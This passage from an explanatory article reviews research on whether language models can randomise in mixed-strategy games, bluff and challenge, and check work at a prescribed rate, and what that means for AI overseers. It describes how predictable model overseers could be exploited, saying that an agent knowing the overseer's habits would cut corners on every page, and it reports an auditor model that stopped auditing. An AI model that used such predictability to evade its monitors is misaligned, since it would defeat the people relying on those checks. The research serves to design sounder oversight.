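When they reasoned before answering, the models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies at the highest multiplier, compared with 96 per cent for the students. As column players, all six models missed the equilibrium shares at both higher multipliers. Luna chose Left in 33.6 per cent of replies at a multiplier of 4 and in 23.1 per cent at 8. Four others chose Left less often at 4 than at 2, but about as often at 8 as at 4. One of these four, Gemini, overshot the equilibrium share, choosing Right almost every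 time. Nemotron didn't adjust, because it picked the action listed first in 95.5 per cent of its replies.

At a multiplier of 2, the shares of Top came out near one half, as they should, but only because all six models nearly always chose whichever action the prompt listed first, and Foster had put each action first in half of the prompts. Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies as row player. At the higher multipliers, Gemma chose Top all 40 times in 65 of 72 versions of the prompt. The models hardly mixed, even though their average looked like mixing, which is a more extreme form of the pattern in the human experiments.

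The models failed to mix even when they could work out the equilibrium. Foster read a sample of 68 replies. All 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and all 20 that Haiku gave as column player worked out the equilibrium probabilities correctly enough to state the mix, then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top. Foster cites earlier work by Alonso Silva that also found models stating an equilibrium and failing to play it.

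In a single encounter with an opponent who mixes at the equilibrium rates, a player can simply pick one of the equally good actions. This becomes a problem when many copies of a language model play, because copies given the same prompt tend to pick the same action, while different people may pick different ones. Anyone who has watched one copy can then predict what the next will do.

### Carrying out a stated probability

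A model could miss the equilibrium because it picks the wrong probabilities or because it can't act on the right ones. To separate these causes, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told each model to choose between two letters, picking one with a stated probability. Foster tested nine probabilities, from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100.

Without help, none of the models could reliably choose between two letters with the probabilities they were given. With reasoning on, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the likelier letter every time the two probabilities differed, and the other two models almost always did. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. When Nemotron answered without reasoning, it chose a letter 56 per cent of the time after being told to choose it one time in a hundred.

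An overseer with this habit would be useless. If it were told to check one page in ten or one in four, it would never check any, and the same is presumably true of one in five. An agent that knew this would cut corners on every page.

Foster next showed the models their own earlier choices over runs of ten decisions. With equal probabilities, five of the six models got close to the right average, but they switched letters in 80 to 99 per cent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma's runs contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would do so in about 12. When the named letter was meant to have a probability of one third, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 runs. The last choices in a run are easy to guess because these models keep each run's totals close to the target proportions.

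A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 solved the problem, with the model choosing how to use the number. Average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 points to 0.9–3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

In the game with prizes, the tool helped only the models that used it. The table shows how often each model drew a number when the prize was 4 or 8 times the base. It also shows how much more often each model chose Top at a multiplier of 8 than at 2, according to Foster's fitted trend. Without the tool, that increase was 46 to 50 points for every model.

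| Model | Decisions in which it drew a number | Rise in Top, in points | Average distance from equilibrium, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | nearly all | 3 | 2.2 |
| Luna | 85% | 6 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron | 94% | 3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen | 62% | 21 | 8.5 |
| Gemini | 38% (at a multiplier of 8) | 26 | 12.0 |
| Gemma | 7% | 49 | 19.1 |

Gemma drew a random number in 98 per cent of its decisions when the prizes were symmetrical and almost never when one was larger. It was able to randomise, but the larger prize led it to reason against doing so.

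Foster then calculated how much an opponent could gain by studying half of a model's replies and playing against the other half. Against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron, the opponent earned about 4 to 14 per cent more than in equilibrium, even with the tool available. The gain was indistinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna.

Quantal response equilibrium describes the direction of these results but does not explain their cause. If the models had a fixed λ per dollar, raising every prize tenfold should have made their play much less noisy, but it moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 points. The models seem to respond to the ratio between prizes, or only to which one is bigger. The evidence is limited because the models played for imaginary money and never saw a result. The commercial models were also not their makers' flagships, and stronger systems may do better.

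### Bluffs and challenges

A game with bluffs and challenges is closer to the situation of an overseer and an agent than *matching pennies*, in which no one does a job badly and no one checks. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play such a game against each other. Each player gets a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high, and the higher claim scores 3 points. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any opposing claim at or above it. If the challenged claim is a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it is honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the honest player gains 2.

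In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A third of the claims at each level from 3 up are bluffs, so a challenge gains 4 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, which averages zero. As in the checking game, players lie just often enough to keep the other side indifferent about checking. Players holding 3 or less should bluff two thirds of the time.

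The models' actual bluffing rates ran from 11 to 73 per cent. A fixed rate for each model predicted choices left out of the estimates at least as well as the equilibrium or any version of quantal response that Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried, so the models seemed to bluff more from habit than from calculation.

How often a model bluffed could depend on how the game was described. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8 per cent of the time when the rules were presented as a story about claims and bluffs, but about 65 per cent of the time when it was given only a formal or a bare description of the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58 or 59 per cent of the time under all three descriptions. The descriptions differed in more than tone, since only the story used the word "bluff" and the other two displayed the range of permitted claims each round. However, the payoffs were the same in all three, so the equilibrium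 bluffing rate should have been the same too.

The paper is also a warning that an average can match a theoretical prediction because of errors. Its first version reported that the models converged on an equilibrium bluffing rate of 34 per cent. That rate was calculated from payoffs that differed from those in the game, and the apparent convergence came from a recording error. Some models had used up their allowance of text on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded each blank as an honest claim of 1. This happened in 1,274 of 1,280 turns for one model, Kimi K2. The blanks pulled the average down to about 34 per cent. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found both errors themselves and published the correction.

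### Equilibrium rates as forecasts

The equilibrium predicted the Leipzig checking rates poorly. In three of the four cases, a forecast that every overseer checks with probability one half comes much closer to the middle of the observed range. In the fourth case, theft, the two forecasts are the same because the experimenters chose payoffs that put the equilibrium at one half. So k/r and g/p are poor first guesses about how people who are new to a game will play.

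The equilibrium is more useful for predicting how each player responds to changes in the other's payoffs. Overseers checked less when penalties rose, and column players avoided the side where the row player's prize was large. But the equilibrium wrongly predicts that the player whose own payoffs change will behave as before. A manager who doubles the penalty should expect less bad work over the next few months as well as fewer checks. Quantal response equilibrium predicts both, but its λ has to be estimated from data on similar people facing similar stakes, and there is no reason to think that a value estimated from students playing for cents applies to an office.

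If the agents are copies of one language model, the spread of outcomes also changes. If each agent independently produced a bad page with probability 0.25, most batches of 100 would have fairly close to 25 bad pages. If the copies all tended to make the same choice, almost none or almost all of the pages would be bad, and a change in the wording of the task could switch the result. A manager can't learn much about that risk from one batch. She would have to try several wordings and look at the results for each separately.

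A language model acting as the overseer may not check at the rate it has worked out or been given. Training doesn't necessarily help. The auditor trained by Agarwal and colleagues almost stopped auditing under fixed rewards. Foster suggests prescribing the probability, where somebody knows the right one, and supplying a random-number tool. If the agent knows about the prescription and nobody can override it, the overseer's operator has a form of commitment and no longer has to accept the mixed equilibrium. In the checking game, the operator should then prescribe a rate slightly above 0.2. But whether an agent would respond by working carefully depends on whether it notices the difference between 0.19 and 0.21, and neither the students nor the models have shown such precision, so a prudent operator would leave a wider margin.
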